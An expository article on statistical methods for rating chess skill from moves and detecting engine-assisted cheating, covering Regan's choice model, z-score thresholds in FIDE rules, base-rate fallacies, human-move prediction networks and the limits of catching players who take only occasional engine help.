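Karpov and Tal shared first place at the Montreal tournament of 1979, each with 12 points from 18 games. Karpov's rating was 2705 and Tal's 2615. Results could not separate them, but Regan computed their IPRs with a later version of the model and the engine Stockfish 11. Karpov's was 2625, plus or minus 155, and Tal's was 2730, plus or minus 185. Their parameters fit their reputations, with Karpov having the better s and Tal the better c. (The values, such as 0.0156 for Karpov's s, are not comparable with the table above because they come from a different engine and version.)

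The IPRs suggest that Tal played better, but the two ranges overlap from 2545 to 2780. The difference is only 105 points, with a margin of error of about 240, so the moves don't settle the question either. Elo's table implies a margin of roughly 130 points for results over 18 games, which is narrower than the margin on either player's IPR.

The estimate for the whole tournament is more precise, at 2575 plus or minus 50. The players' average rating of 2621 is just inside that range. Regan had earlier obtained 2588 for the same tournament with Rybka 3, so changing the engine and the version of the model made little difference to the average. Regan was surprised that the figure was so low for such a famous field. According to *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a set of lecture slides, today's elite regularly reach 2800 or more.

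The margin of error shrinks as moves accumulate. These examples come from Regan's compendium, with the 40% widening applied in the last column:

| Games | Moves | IPR | 95% margin | Widened margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan Anand, 2008 title match | 279 | 2723 | ±217 | ±304 |
| Alexander Alekhine, 1927 title match | 1,035 | 2812 | ±81 | ±113 |
| All players, Wijk aan Zee 2012 | 6,092 | 2723 | ±42 | ±59 |
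| Elite tournaments of 1996–2012, together | 51,962 | 2742 | ±14 | ±20 |

The margin is roughly 3,300 divided by the square root of the number of moves. At 30 moves a game, estimating an IPR to within 100 points therefore takes about 36 games, or about 70 with the widened margins. The margin can also differ between players who make similar numbers of moves. In a 1919 match between Capablanca and Boris Kostić, each player made about 185 relevant moves, but the margin was 183 points for Capablanca and 300 for Kostić, whose IPR was about 1,000 points lower.

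Skill estimates from a single tournament can be far off for individual players. Regan computed IPRs for the 31 players in the 2011 Canadian Open with Canadian ratings of at least 2400, using about 290 moves each. The IPRs ranged from 1939 to 2963, with a standard deviation of 218. Ratings based on the same players' results in the event had a standard deviation of 157. One player had an IPR of 2790 and a results-based rating of 2342. The average IPR was only 50 points above the average results-based rating, so the method did much better for the group than for individuals.

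An earlier analysis of this tournament also casts doubt on whether IPRs are independent of the opponent. Regan and colleagues found that 21 of the leading players had an average IPR of 2557 across all the games analysed, but only 2459 in games against opponents with FIDE ratings of 2400 or more. The model may therefore overrate players when they beat weaker opponents. They suggested it might also favour positional players over tactical ones because, like centipawn loss, it does not measure how well a player sets the opponent problems. Regan still listed this as a possible flaw in 2024, after adding a third parameter and retraining the model on games from 2010–2019 at every 25 points of rating from 1025 to 2825.

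### Whether moves are independent

The choice model treats each move as independent of the others. This assumption lets a statistician multiply the probabilities of different moves, or add them to predict a match rate. Regan and Haworth acknowledged that the assumption is false, because players often make several moves as part of one plan. Several moves in a bad plan may be bad for the same reason, so they should count as less evidence than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

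Mistakes also affect the moves that follow. *Errors in Chess Impair Subsequent Performance of Novices, But Not Experts*, a study of more than a million online games, found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% after an error. As its title says, the effect appears in novices but not experts, so the assumption should do less harm with grandmasters than with beginners.

A more direct test is whether earlier positions help to predict the next move. They would not if each choice depended only on the current position and the player's skill. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict human moves from the position and both players' ratings. Without earlier positions, their network predicted 54.0% of moves correctly. Adding the previous seven positions raised this to 55.4%, and adding the previous 31 gave no further gain. The improvement shrank steadily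 as players' ratings rose.

This shows that past positions carry information, but not necessarily that one decision influences the next. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history helps because it reveals something about the player. A rating describes a player only approximately, and seven earlier positions may show that they are playing carelessly that day or like to attack.

Dependence between moves makes the margins of error too narrow, because the sample contains less evidence than the same number of independent moves would. It does not bias the expected number of matches or the expected loss. Regan argues that a simple correction is enough because the dependence is mostly between neighbouring moves. The correction widens the standard deviations by an amount that varies with rating, which Regan determined from millions of trials on random samples of the training games. The 40% widening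 in the compendium is equivalent to throwing away about half the moves.

In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) object that totals over a game discard the order of good and bad moves, and they propose statistics that retain it.

### Bayesian inference

Two years before the choice model, the same researchers had tried a simpler approach with a colleague. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan (2009), in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, described a player by one parameter, also called c. A move that is worse than the best by v pawns has a probability proportional to

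(v + 0.1)^(−c)

When c is 0, the player chooses at random, and higher values make better moves more likely. The calculation starts with every value of c equally likely. After each move, it multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a player with that value would have made the move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average of the final distribution is the skill estimate, and the spread of the distribution is the uncertainty.

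Di Fatta and colleagues applied this to seven groups of players, using between about 12,700 and 31,000 moves for each group. The average c rose steadily from 1.07 for players rated 2100 to 1.32 for those rated 2700. Even with this much data, the 95% ranges for the 2600 and 2700 groups overlapped, at 1.27–1.33 and 1.29–1.35. They also estimated c for each player in 602 single games between players rated about 2400. Winners averaged 1.230 and losers 1.149, a wider gap than between the 2100 and 2200 groups. Players who drew averaged slightly more than winners, at 1.234, perhaps because a player who is already winning can make small errors and still win.

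This approach gives a full range of plausible skill levels that an analyst can update after every move, and it has only one parameter to interpret. But it multiplies the probabilities as if moves were independent, so it understates the uncertainty if they are not. One parameter also cannot distinguish a player who makes many small mistakes from one who makes occasional large blunders. In the three-move position above, with losses measured in raw pawns, the 2009 formula gives a 2700 player a 6% chance of making the serious mistake, about nine times the later model's figure.

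### Networks that predict human moves

The original choice model always rates the engine's top move as the most likely, so it cannot predict when most players of a certain level will fall into a trap. Regan later added a term for how a move's value changes as the engine searches deeper, because people are tempted by moves that look good in a shallow search but bad in a deeper one. With this term, the model predicts an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions, and its predictions are right two to three percentage points more often.

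Neural networks can go further because their input is the board itself instead of an engine's values. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network based on the design of the chess program AlphaZero but trained to predict the next move a human made instead of the best one. Maia does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse. It has nine versions, each trained on players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Its accuracy was lowest, at 46%, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That equalled the highest accuracy of any version of the engines Stockfish and Leela at any level.

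The nine versions learned separately, so their predictions for the same position did not have to change smoothly with skill. A single network, *Maia-2* (2024), replaced them. It takes both players' ratings as inputs and learned from Lichess games played over nearly eleven years. It sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers to represent each one (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). In 2026 Monroe and colleagues released Maia-3, which uses a continuous scale of ratings. In a test on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Another successor, *UniMaia* (2026), takes instructions in ordinary language.

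These networks predict moves from a rating, but an analyst could use Bayes' rule to infer a rating from moves, as with the 2009 model. The analyst would enter each possible rating in turn and see which one made the player's moves most probable. This estimate could account for positions that engines evaluate as equal but people find difficult, which the choice model cannot do.

Such a rating, however, would measure how closely a player's moves resemble those of people at a certain level on Lichess, rather than how good the moves are. If the standard of play at a given online rating changed over time, the network would reflect the change, so it could not check independently for rating inflation as Regan and Haworth did. The network also needs plenty of human games at each level, and the test set had only 205 positions from games with ratings above 2850. It would have no comparable human games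 for a player stronger than any human, whereas the choice model needs only a judge stronger than that player.

Better prediction will not remove all the uncertainty either. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and middling players has a ceiling of around 50%, because these players' choices are so inconsistent. They expect more progress with strong players, whose moves are more regular but harder to explain.

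### Updating Elo after every game from its moves

*Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) uses moves to correct the Elo rating rather than replace it. It uses the drift-diffusion model from neuroscience, in which a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary.

In their system, each move by the player changes a running total by an amount that depends on how the move's centipawn loss compares with what is normal for the player's rating. Every move that is no worse than expected adds the same amount, larger losses add less, and serious mistakes subtract. The opponent's moves count in the opposite direction, and all moves count for less when the players are badly mismatched. When the total reaches its upper or lower boundary, a correction to the player's Elo rating rises or falls by a fixed number of points. Older corrections fade with each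 new game, so the corrected rating stays within a fixed distance of the ordinary one.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on about 10 million Lichess games from January 2019, excluding the fastest games and players with fewer than 100 games. They looked at periods when a player's rating was clearly rising or falling. The corrected rating reached each new level an average of 0.28 games before the ordinary rating. The correction was in the right direction 53.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger corrections were more reliable, and on average 74% of the total adjustment was in the right direction. The correction had almost no correlation with the rating change in the next game, and a correlation of only about 0.03 with changes over several games.

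A lead of about a quarter of a game is very small for a method that requires an engine to analyse every move. The test also defined the right direction by smoothing the player's Elo ratings, including later ones. The result therefore shows that the correction slightly anticipates the Elo rating, not that it is closer to the player's true skill.

The system's main advantage is that a chess site could add it without disturbing its existing ratings. The limit on the correction makes this possible, but because of that limit, any drift in the old rating carries over to the new one, and players who have no rating cannot be covered. Counting the opponent's moves partly controls for difficulty, because both players are in the same game, but a player's rating can again rise because the opponent played badly.

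## Testing whether someone played too well

The choice model can also test whether a player had help. A statistician starts from the player's rating rather than inferring one from the moves, predicts how often an honest player of that strength would find the engine's first choice in the same positions, and checks whether this player found it too often. *Computer move?*, a review of the method by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes the test as a comparison of a player's IPR with their Elo rating. *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (Regan, 2017) separates the test from the IPR calculation. Calculating an IPR requires fitting s and c to the small sample of the player's own games, while the test uses values from thousands of other people's games.

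### The z-score

For position i, let r_i be the predicted chance that the player picks the engine's first choice. The expected number of matches is the sum of the r_i. If the moves are independent, each position adds r_i(1 − r_i) to the variance, so

z = (observed matches − Σ r_i) / √(Σ r_i(1 − r_i))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded the expected total. Suppose a player faces 200 positions and r is 0.55 in each. The expected total is 110 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.0. If the player matches the engine 135 times, z is about 3.6. An honest player would score that high roughly once in 5,000 tries.

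This z still needs the correction for dependence between moves. Widening the standard deviation by a quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, lowers z to 2.8, which an honest player would reach about once in 400 tries. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers z by only 10–15%, which would leave it between 3.0 and 3.2 here. Even a moderate change in this correction can alter the odds severalfold.

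The spread of r across positions matters as well as its average. If r is 0.9 in half of the 200 positions and 0.2 in the other half, the expected total is still 110, but the standard deviation falls to 5 because each move is less uncertain. The same 135 matches then give a z of 5.

A parallel test uses average error. On each turn, the expected loss is the sum of each move's loss times its probability. The variance is the sum of each squared loss times its probability, minus the square of the expected loss. In the three-move position from the previous section, a player rated 2700 has an expected scaled loss of 0.0347 and a standard deviation of 0.061. Over 200 such positions, the standard deviation of the average is 0.061/√200, or about 0.0043. If the player chooses the best move 160 times and the slightly inferior one 40 times, the average loss is 0.020, and z is (0.0347 − 0.020)/0.0043,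 or about 3.4. The match test gives a z of 3.6 for the same moves. Because both tests use the same choices, their results are not independent evidence.

Regan also runs a third test, which counts a move as a match if the engine rates it equal to its own first choice. The rate on this test is usually three or four percentage points above the ordinary match rate.

Several details of the procedure favour the player. Regan drops opening moves that players rated 2300 or more have played in other games, since the player may have memorised them. He also starts from the player's rating after the tournament, which already reflects a good result, and then uses the model parameters for a player about 25 points stronger.

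### Why a fixed match rate does not work

Regan (2013) argues in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* that a simpler rule, punishing anyone who matches the engine on, say, 70% of moves, would fail for two reasons. Stronger players match the engine more often, so the same rate is more surprising in a weaker player. The expected rate also depends on the positions a player faces. At Montreal in 1979, Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9%, but the model's expected rates for the positions they faced were 56.8% for Tal and only 51.0% for Karpov.

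A player can also match the engine often and still score poorly. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of moves at the 2012 Aeroflot Open but scored only 3.5 points from nine games. The model's predicted rate for a 2700 player in the same positions was 61.7%. If the games had about 250 relevant moves, z would be about 2.4 before any correction, which is unremarkable in a large tournament. When Regan ran the engine in the mode that evaluates every move, the match rate fell to 64%.

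### Checking the test on honest games

A z-score is only useful if honest players' scores follow the bell curve. Regan checks this by building virtual players, drawing nine random games at a given rating level and taking one side of each. The 2017 talk describes 10,000 such players at each level from 1600 to 2700. The predicted ranges fitted closely between 2300 and 2500. Elsewhere they were wider than necessary, which makes false positives less likely.

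This is a good check on dependence between moves within a game, but a weaker one on dependence between games, because each virtual player is a mixture of different people. A real player may be in unusually good form for a whole tournament, or have a style that suits the engine, and random mixing removes most of the effect of either.

### Screening and the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, so Regan first screens players with one that takes five to ten minutes. The screening test compares a player's match rate and average loss with the averages for their rating. It converts the result to a Raw Outlier Index, which has the same scale as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The expected score is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Regan calls 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red.

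Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, tells tournament officials how to use these scores. Officials may dismiss a complaint about a player whose index is below 60 unless there is more specific evidence. Above 60, they may investigate further. A score of 65 occurs about 1 time in 750, so officials can expect one or two at a very large event. They can respond by watching the player and the spectators more closely. If the player has beaten several much stronger opponents, they can also check the opponents' moves, which often contain more mistakes than usual.

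Screening reduces two biases in amateur accusations. It runs the engine in a fixed way, so an accuser cannot choose the search depth that gives the most convenient match count. By default it also covers turns 9 to 60 of every game, which prevents the accuser from selecting only the stretch where the player's moves best match the engine's.

But the screening test ignores the difficulty of the positions. The full test most often shows that the player's positions were more forcing than usual, so a high match rate was expected. According to Regan, a player with a screening score above 65 often has a completely normal z-score in the full test.

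The coin-toss scale can also make a screening score look more precise than it is. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 on the index while taking only four points from nine games. On a true bell curve, a score that high should occur once in about 3.5 million honest results. Regan estimates that prize-giving FIDE events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so such a score should appear about once every 35 years. More likely, the screening test produces extreme scores too often. Regan said in 2017 that the standard deviation was nominally 5 but set to about 7 in practice, which would make a score of 70 a 1-in-470 event instead of 1 in 30,000.

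### Thresholds and FIDE's rules

In 2013 Regan distinguished three uses of a z-score. It can alert officials during a tournament, support other evidence of cheating, or stand alone as an indication of cheating. For the last use, Regan asked for a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5.

Regan's method, the only one FIDE currently approves, combines the three tests into a single z-score. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since 18 November 2024, set the threshold at 5.00 for games over the board and 4.25 for online games when statistics are the only evidence. When there is other evidence, FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 or more as support.

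| z | Chance of an honest result this high | Expected among 10,000 honest results | FIDE's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 62 | Support for other evidence |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 13.5 | |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 0.3 | |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 0.1 | Statistics alone, online |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.003 | Statistics alone, over the board |

A z-score above the standalone threshold creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE's Fair Play Commission then opens disciplinary proceedings, the player must prove their innocence. FIDE also counts sandbagging as cheating, but this presumption covers only players who did too well. A complaint based only on someone playing above their rating counts as manifestly unfounded, and the person who made it can receive a warning.

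FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) contained the same thresholds. FIDE (2025) updated its fair-play definitions in December, and FIDE (2026) lists no change to the thresholds among its Council and General Assembly decisions up to September.

FIDE chose different thresholds for in-person and online play because cheating is much more common online. It aims for "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which it takes to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online. For in-person play, dividing 3.5 million by 5,000 or 10,000 leaves odds of 700 or 350 to 1 that the player cheated. For online play, dividing 94,000 by 100 leaves odds of about 940 to 1.

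The figure of 1 in 3.5 million is hard to check. Regan's simulations include millions of virtual players, but they recombine the same limited set of games, and real tournaments don't produce enough honest results to measure something so rare. The figure therefore depends on the bell curve staying accurate far beyond the range with much independent data.

### Testing thousands of players

A high z-score is much less surprising when a statistician has tested many people. Among 10,000 results from honest players, about 13.5 will exceed z = 3 on average, and 0.3 will exceed z = 4. Among 100,000, about 135 will exceed 3 and three will exceed 4. Regan uses the name Littlewood's law for the principle that in any group of 1,000 people, you can expect one to have a 1-in-1,000 result.

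A test for playing too well should account for more players than the statistician tested. If a spectator notices a brilliant performance and asks for a test, the spectator has already chosen that player from everyone in the hall. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Regan advises counting everyone who could have attracted the same attention, including players in other tournaments that weekend, month or year.

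One way to allow for this is to raise the threshold as the number of players grows. In a tournament of 500 honest players, keeping the chance of any false positive at about 1% requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000 per test, or a z of about 4.1. For 100,000 results a year, the same rule requires a z of about 5.2, slightly above FIDE's threshold.

Old games offer another check, because players then had no access to engines strong enough to help them. Oxera cites a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, who analysed 120,000 games from before 2005 and concluded that Regan's method would have made at least 92 players look suspicious. Regan objects that they seem to have misunderstood the procedure. If a statistician ranks players against each other and treats the rank as a z-score, someone always comes first, even when nobody did anything unusual. The actual test compares each player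 with a prediction for the positions that player faced. The study is good evidence that honest players can match engines very closely, but weaker evidence about the full test's false-positive rate.

Testing many players can also reveal cheating in a group without identifying the cheaters. In September 2020, Regan analysed 689 competitors in an online European youth championship and found four clear cases. The results also suggested that at least four of another five players were probably cheating, but the evidence was not strong enough to flag any one of them.

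### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose one player in 1,000 cheats, and the test flags half of all cheaters at z = 3. Among 10,000 players, it flags five of the 10 cheaters and about 13.5 honest players, so only about 27% of the flagged players cheated.

It would be easy to look at one of these players and say that an honest person has only a 1-in-741 chance of scoring so high, so the odds are 740 to 1 that this person cheated. That is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an honest player gets a high score with the chance that a player with a high score is honest. The correct calculation also needs the base rate and the power:

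odds that a flagged player cheated = (cheaters / honest players) × (power / false-positive rate)

In the example, the odds that a flagged player cheated are (1/999) × (0.5/0.00135), or about 0.37 to 1. The next table shows the share of flagged players who cheated at different base rates and thresholds, assuming the test catches half of the cheaters in each case.

| Base rate of cheating | z above 3 | z above 4 | z above 5 |
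|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 61% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 88% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

At z = 4, a flagged player is almost certainly a cheater if one player in 50 cheats, but has a large chance of being innocent if the rate is one in 10,000. At high thresholds, the table overstates the probability that a flagged player cheated, because fewer cheaters reach them. If only one cheater in 20 reaches z = 5, the 99.4% in the top row falls to about 95%, which is below FIDE's standard of proof.

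Regan argued in a 2022 talk that low power does not weaken the conclusion, because if a test catches only a tenth of cheaters, a brilliant honest player is also only a tenth as likely to get a high score. This holds if the test understates every unusual performance, but not if the scores are correctly calibrated and cheaters escape because they take little help. Turk and Polson find that someone who consults an engine for only a handful of moves per game is very hard to catch from move quality alone. In that case, the test catches fewer cheaters while its false-positive rate stays the same, so a larger share of the flagged players are honest.

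Other evidence changes the base rate. Suppose an official finds a phone in a player's pocket, and 30% of players caught this way are cheating. If half of those cheaters exceed z = 2.5, about 97% of players with both a phone and a score that high are cheating. This is why FIDE accepts a much lower z-score when there is other evidence.

The other evidence has to be relevant, though. Regan gives the example of a player who wears green sneakers. Few players do, but sneakers have nothing to do with cheating, and an investigator who looks for oddities after seeing a high score will always find one. A heavy sweater in hot June weather is more relevant because it could hide a device. But an investigator who checks for ten such signs has ten times as many chances to find one in an honest player.

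### Wrong baselines

The z-score also depends on the rating entered into the model. If the rating is too low, the model predicts too few matches with the engine, and ordinary play looks suspicious. In Regan's 2013 figures, the match rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points, so a player underrated by 200 points will match the engine about three percentage points more often than the model predicts. Over 250 moves, that is about one standard deviation, which raises an honest player's chance of exceeding z = 3 from 0.135% to about 2.3%, a 17-fold increase.

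More data makes this problem worse. The error in the baseline stays at three percentage points while the standard deviation shrinks, so over 1,000 moves the same player would average a z of nearly 2 without any help. Flaws in the model have a similar effect. In *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model*, Regan (2023) is comfortable using the full test on as few as 50 moves but warns of problems when a sample has far more than 500.

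Children and teenagers are the most likely to have ratings that are too low, because they can improve faster than their ratings rise. The pandemic made this much worse by stopping most in-person tournaments. Regan's *Pandemic Lag* (2021) gives the example of Annie Wang, who won the US Junior Women's Championship in July 2021. Her FIDE rating had been 2384 since April 2020, while Regan estimated her strength at 2482.

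To correct for this, Regan added 15 points for each month since April 2020 to most juniors' ratings, and 25 for those born in 2008 or later, with smaller increases for players above 2000. By July 2021 this came to 225 or 375 points for a junior below that level. Three US championships that month provided a test:

| Championship | Average official rating | Adjusted rating | Average IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
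| Junior women | 2101 | 2300 | 2337 |
| Junior men | 2492 | 2550 | 2527 |
| Seniors | 2494 | no adjustment | 2459 |

Each IPR has a margin of error of about 80 points. The junior women clearly played far above their official ratings and close to the adjusted ones. The results for the other two groups are too imprecise to conclude much from.

A correction that is right on average can still give a particular player the wrong baseline. Some juniors barely improved during the pandemic, and Regan found no sign of the effect in the lower divisions of the UK's online junior leagues. The correction also relied partly on online events where some players were cheating. If Regan removed too few of the highest scores, cheating would inflate the estimate of how fast juniors improve. If he removed too many, the estimate would exclude some of the fastest honest improvers. *Pandemic Lag* lists this problem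 among its uncertainties and calls the formula a rough estimate. In individual cases, Regan works out a more specific rating for the player, so the result depends partly on expert judgment.

Ratings can also differ between regions. Regan still listed the size of these differences as an open question in 2024, along with how skill at fast chess relates to ratings from slow chess.

Time controls, the limits on players' thinking time, raise a similar problem. Players usually make more mistakes when they have less time, so a baseline from slow games is too high for blitz and may hide cheating, while a baseline from fast games makes honest play in a slow game look suspicious. Regan uses separate screening baselines for slow, rapid and blitz chess, all from in-person events. A format between these categories has no obvious baseline, and FIDE approved a proposal for new "Fast Standard" time limits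 in September 2026.

Regan lists several reasonable defences an accused player can use to challenge other parts of the calculation. The player may be more tactical or more positional than most people with the same rating, may have prepared certain moves at home, or may have played a series of moves as part of one plan. Different engines may also disagree about the critical moves, so Regan repeats the test with more than one engine.

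### Detection on Chess.com and Lichess

The large chess sites have more evidence than a tournament official, but they disclose less about how they use it. *Chess cheating* (2022) describes a "Strength Score" that Chess.com computes from measures such as centipawn loss, using an algorithm it has apparently not published. Regan says that simple indices like this, including an earlier Chess.com measure called CAPS, do not account for the difficulty of a player's positions. Lichess publishes the code of Kaladin, a machine-learning tool for finding cheaters, but does not say whether it also uses private tools.

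Both the 2013 and 2022 talks describe evidence that online sites can collect beyond the moves. Sites can record mouse clicks, whether the player switches to another window, and the exact time the player takes over each move. A player who takes about seven seconds over every move, whether it is forced or very difficult, may be waiting for an engine. Sites can also check whether the moves fit those a particular engine tends to play.

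If a site can express each kind of evidence as a z-score, it can combine them. For two independent scores with equal weight,

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

If move quality and behaviour each give 3.5, the combined score is 4.95, and the odds of an honest player scoring at least that high are about 1 in 2.7 million. Neither score alone would meet FIDE's online threshold. But this formula requires the two scores to be independent among honest players. If their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because players who are concentrating well both play better and switch windows less, the correct divisor is √3. The combined score is then 4.04, and the odds are about 1 in 37,000.

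A site could instead train a neural network to recognise cheating directly. Oxera describes a 2021 attempt by Patria and colleagues, who trained networks on 5,000 Lichess games. On new games the networks were right only 52–57% of the time, barely better than guessing. One problem was that the researchers knew which players Lichess had banned but not which moves those players had cheated on, so they had to label every move by a banned player as a cheat. Regan avoids neural networks because they may fail unpredictably. He prefers a method that can explain its results, even if it is less sensitive.

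Even a very low error rate can flag many honest performances when a site hosts enough games. Chess.com hosts more than 400 million games a month, according to Front Office Sports, or more than 800 million performances, counting each player separately. If Chess.com tested each performance on its own at FIDE's online threshold of 4.25, it would flag about 8,500 honest ones every month. A site can reduce this number by analyzing many games together and by using evidence other than moves.

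According to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those players were honest without knowing the site's thresholds and how it tested them. Chess.com says it granted only about 0.3% of roughly 39,000 appeals in 2023. That figure is not an estimate of the false-positive rate, because the company was reviewing its own decisions and an honest player may have no way to prove they played without help.

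## Catching help on only a few moves

A player who consults an engine on every move soon matches its choices far more often than an honest player would, but one who consults it only once or twice a game may not. How much this matters depends on how much such limited help benefits the player.

### The value of one or two moves

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured the value of limited help by having weak engines play each other. Both sides were copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500. A third copy, set to 3190, monitored the game and could choose a few of White's moves. Each condition covered a million games, so chance affects the average scores by only about 0.001.

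| Help for White | Average score | Equivalent Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 | 8 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 | 60 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | 151 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | 266 |

The last column uses the Elo formula solved for the rating difference, D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). White's 10 points without help reflect the advantage of moving first. Help on one well-chosen move therefore adds about 140 points, and help on two adds about 255. Most of this gain depends on timing, since help at five random moments adds only about 50 points and help at one adds nothing. With a simpler way of choosing the moments, White scored 0.838 with up to three assisted moves and 0.907 with up to four. When three assisted moves were available, White used all three in only 44% of games.

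People would gain less because they are worse at winning from good positions. Keren compared the engines with people rated 1500–1520 on Lichess who had reached equally good positions, and the people scored about 0.08 less on average. Subtracting this gives people an expected score of about 0.63 with help on one well-chosen move, an advantage of roughly 90 rating points. Even that may be too high, because the gap was wider for large advantages late in the game, the kind that well-timed help can produce. From positions with an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines scored 0.81 and the people 0.64.

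Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports a similar guess about human players by Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, who thought that one yes-or-no answer per game, on whether a sacrifice works, could be worth 150 rating points. Regan considered this estimate reliable. It is close to Keren's result for engines, but Anand was describing a hint to a strong player, while Keren's helper supplied whole moves to a player almost 1,700 points weaker than itself.

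### How little a few moves change the z-score

Suppose a player without help would match the engine on 45% of 270 moves in a nine-game tournament. The standard deviation of the total is about 8.2 matches. If the player takes help on one move per game, and would have found a third of those moves anyway, the help adds six matches and raises the z-score by about 0.7 on average. Two assisted moves per game raise it by about 1.5, well short of the 2.5 that FIDE accepts as support for other evidence. To reach an average z of 5, the player would need help on nearly seven moves per game. The test based on average error may respond more strongly, because well-timed help prevents large mistakes.

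One assisted move per game, or one in 30, raises the match rate by only about 2.2 percentage points, the same as being underrated by about 150 points. The match rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a player who takes this much help from an honest player whose rating is out of date. If the baseline were perfect, analysing more games would help, and the average z would reach 5 after about 420 games.

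Regan told Goldowsky that an isolated move is "almost uncatchable" by the regular methods, and described two untested ideas for such cases. One is to look at moves where several choices are equally good. If an honest player has a one-in-four chance of picking the engine's choice each time, the probability of matching it five times out of five is about 1 in 1,000. In the other, which resembles a police line-up, an official tells Regan how many moves in a game are suspicious, and Regan tries to identify them. If there are three among 30 moves, the chance of picking all three at random is 1 in 4,060.

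Both ideas need a reason for suspecting particular moves that does not depend on whether they match the engine's choices. Otherwise the investigator could select moves because they match, and the match rate among them would be high whether or not the player had help.

In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan also responds to the criticism that his method misses players who cheat only on critical moves. If their results look ordinary, the method does not flag them. He is more concerned about scores somewhat above the usual range, because either light cheating or an honest player's good weekend can produce them.

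### Where the good moves fall

Turk and Polson argue that part of the problem is the use of totals. Suppose an honest player has a 90% chance of matching the engine in an easy position and a 20% chance in a hard one. One player matches only in the easy position, and another matches only in the hard one. Both have one match against an expected 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so both have a z-score of −0.2. But an honest player would produce the first pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

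The two players get the same unweighted total because it counts matches regardless of where they occurred. Average loss has the same limitation. The positions' difficulty affects the expected total, but not how much each match counts.

This limitation comes from the totals, not the choice model. Regan and Haworth's model gives a probability to each move played, and multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. In the example, the likelihoods differ by a factor of 36. A statistician could use the likelihood to compare honest play with a model of selective cheating, or give more weight to matches in hard positions. But as with maximum likelihood fitting, a few inaccurate probabilities could distort the result.

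Turk and Polson propose a different statistic, which measures whether accuracy rises just after positions become hard. For a player's move t, let c_t be the complexity of the position and q_t the quality of the move. The statistic, called a Lévy area, is

A = ½ × Σ (c_(t−1) × q_t − c_t × q_(t−1))

The first product is large when a good move follows a hard position, and the second is large when a good move comes just before a hard position. Suppose a player makes six moves. The second and fifth positions are hard and have a complexity of 1, and the others have a complexity of 0. Two of the moves are good and have a quality of 1, and the others have a quality of 0.

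| Good moves | Number of good moves | Lévy area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, just before the hard positions | 2 | −1 |
| 2 and 5, in the hard positions | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 6, just after the hard positions | 2 | +1 |

The zero in the middle row is a serious problem because a cheater would normally ask the engine about a hard position and play its answer there, not one move later. If quality rises in proportion to the complexity of the current position, the two products cancel and A is zero apart from noise. The same happens if quality falls in proportion to complexity, as Turk and Polson assume for an honest player. The statistic therefore cannot distinguish honest play from help that takes effect immediately.

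The full test combines six Lévy areas, one for each pair of four measurements: move number, complexity, quality and the running count of engine matches. The area for complexity and the running count may respond to immediate help. But the main simulations generate only delayed help, and in them the area for complexity and quality alone worked almost as well as all six together.

### Testing after every game

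Turk and Polson also want to avoid the false positives that come from testing a player repeatedly. *Littlewood's Law* describes a professional who plays 150 tournaments over 25 years. If an honest player has a 1% chance of a false positive in each tournament, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

Their solution uses e-values. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic with an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the player is honest. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

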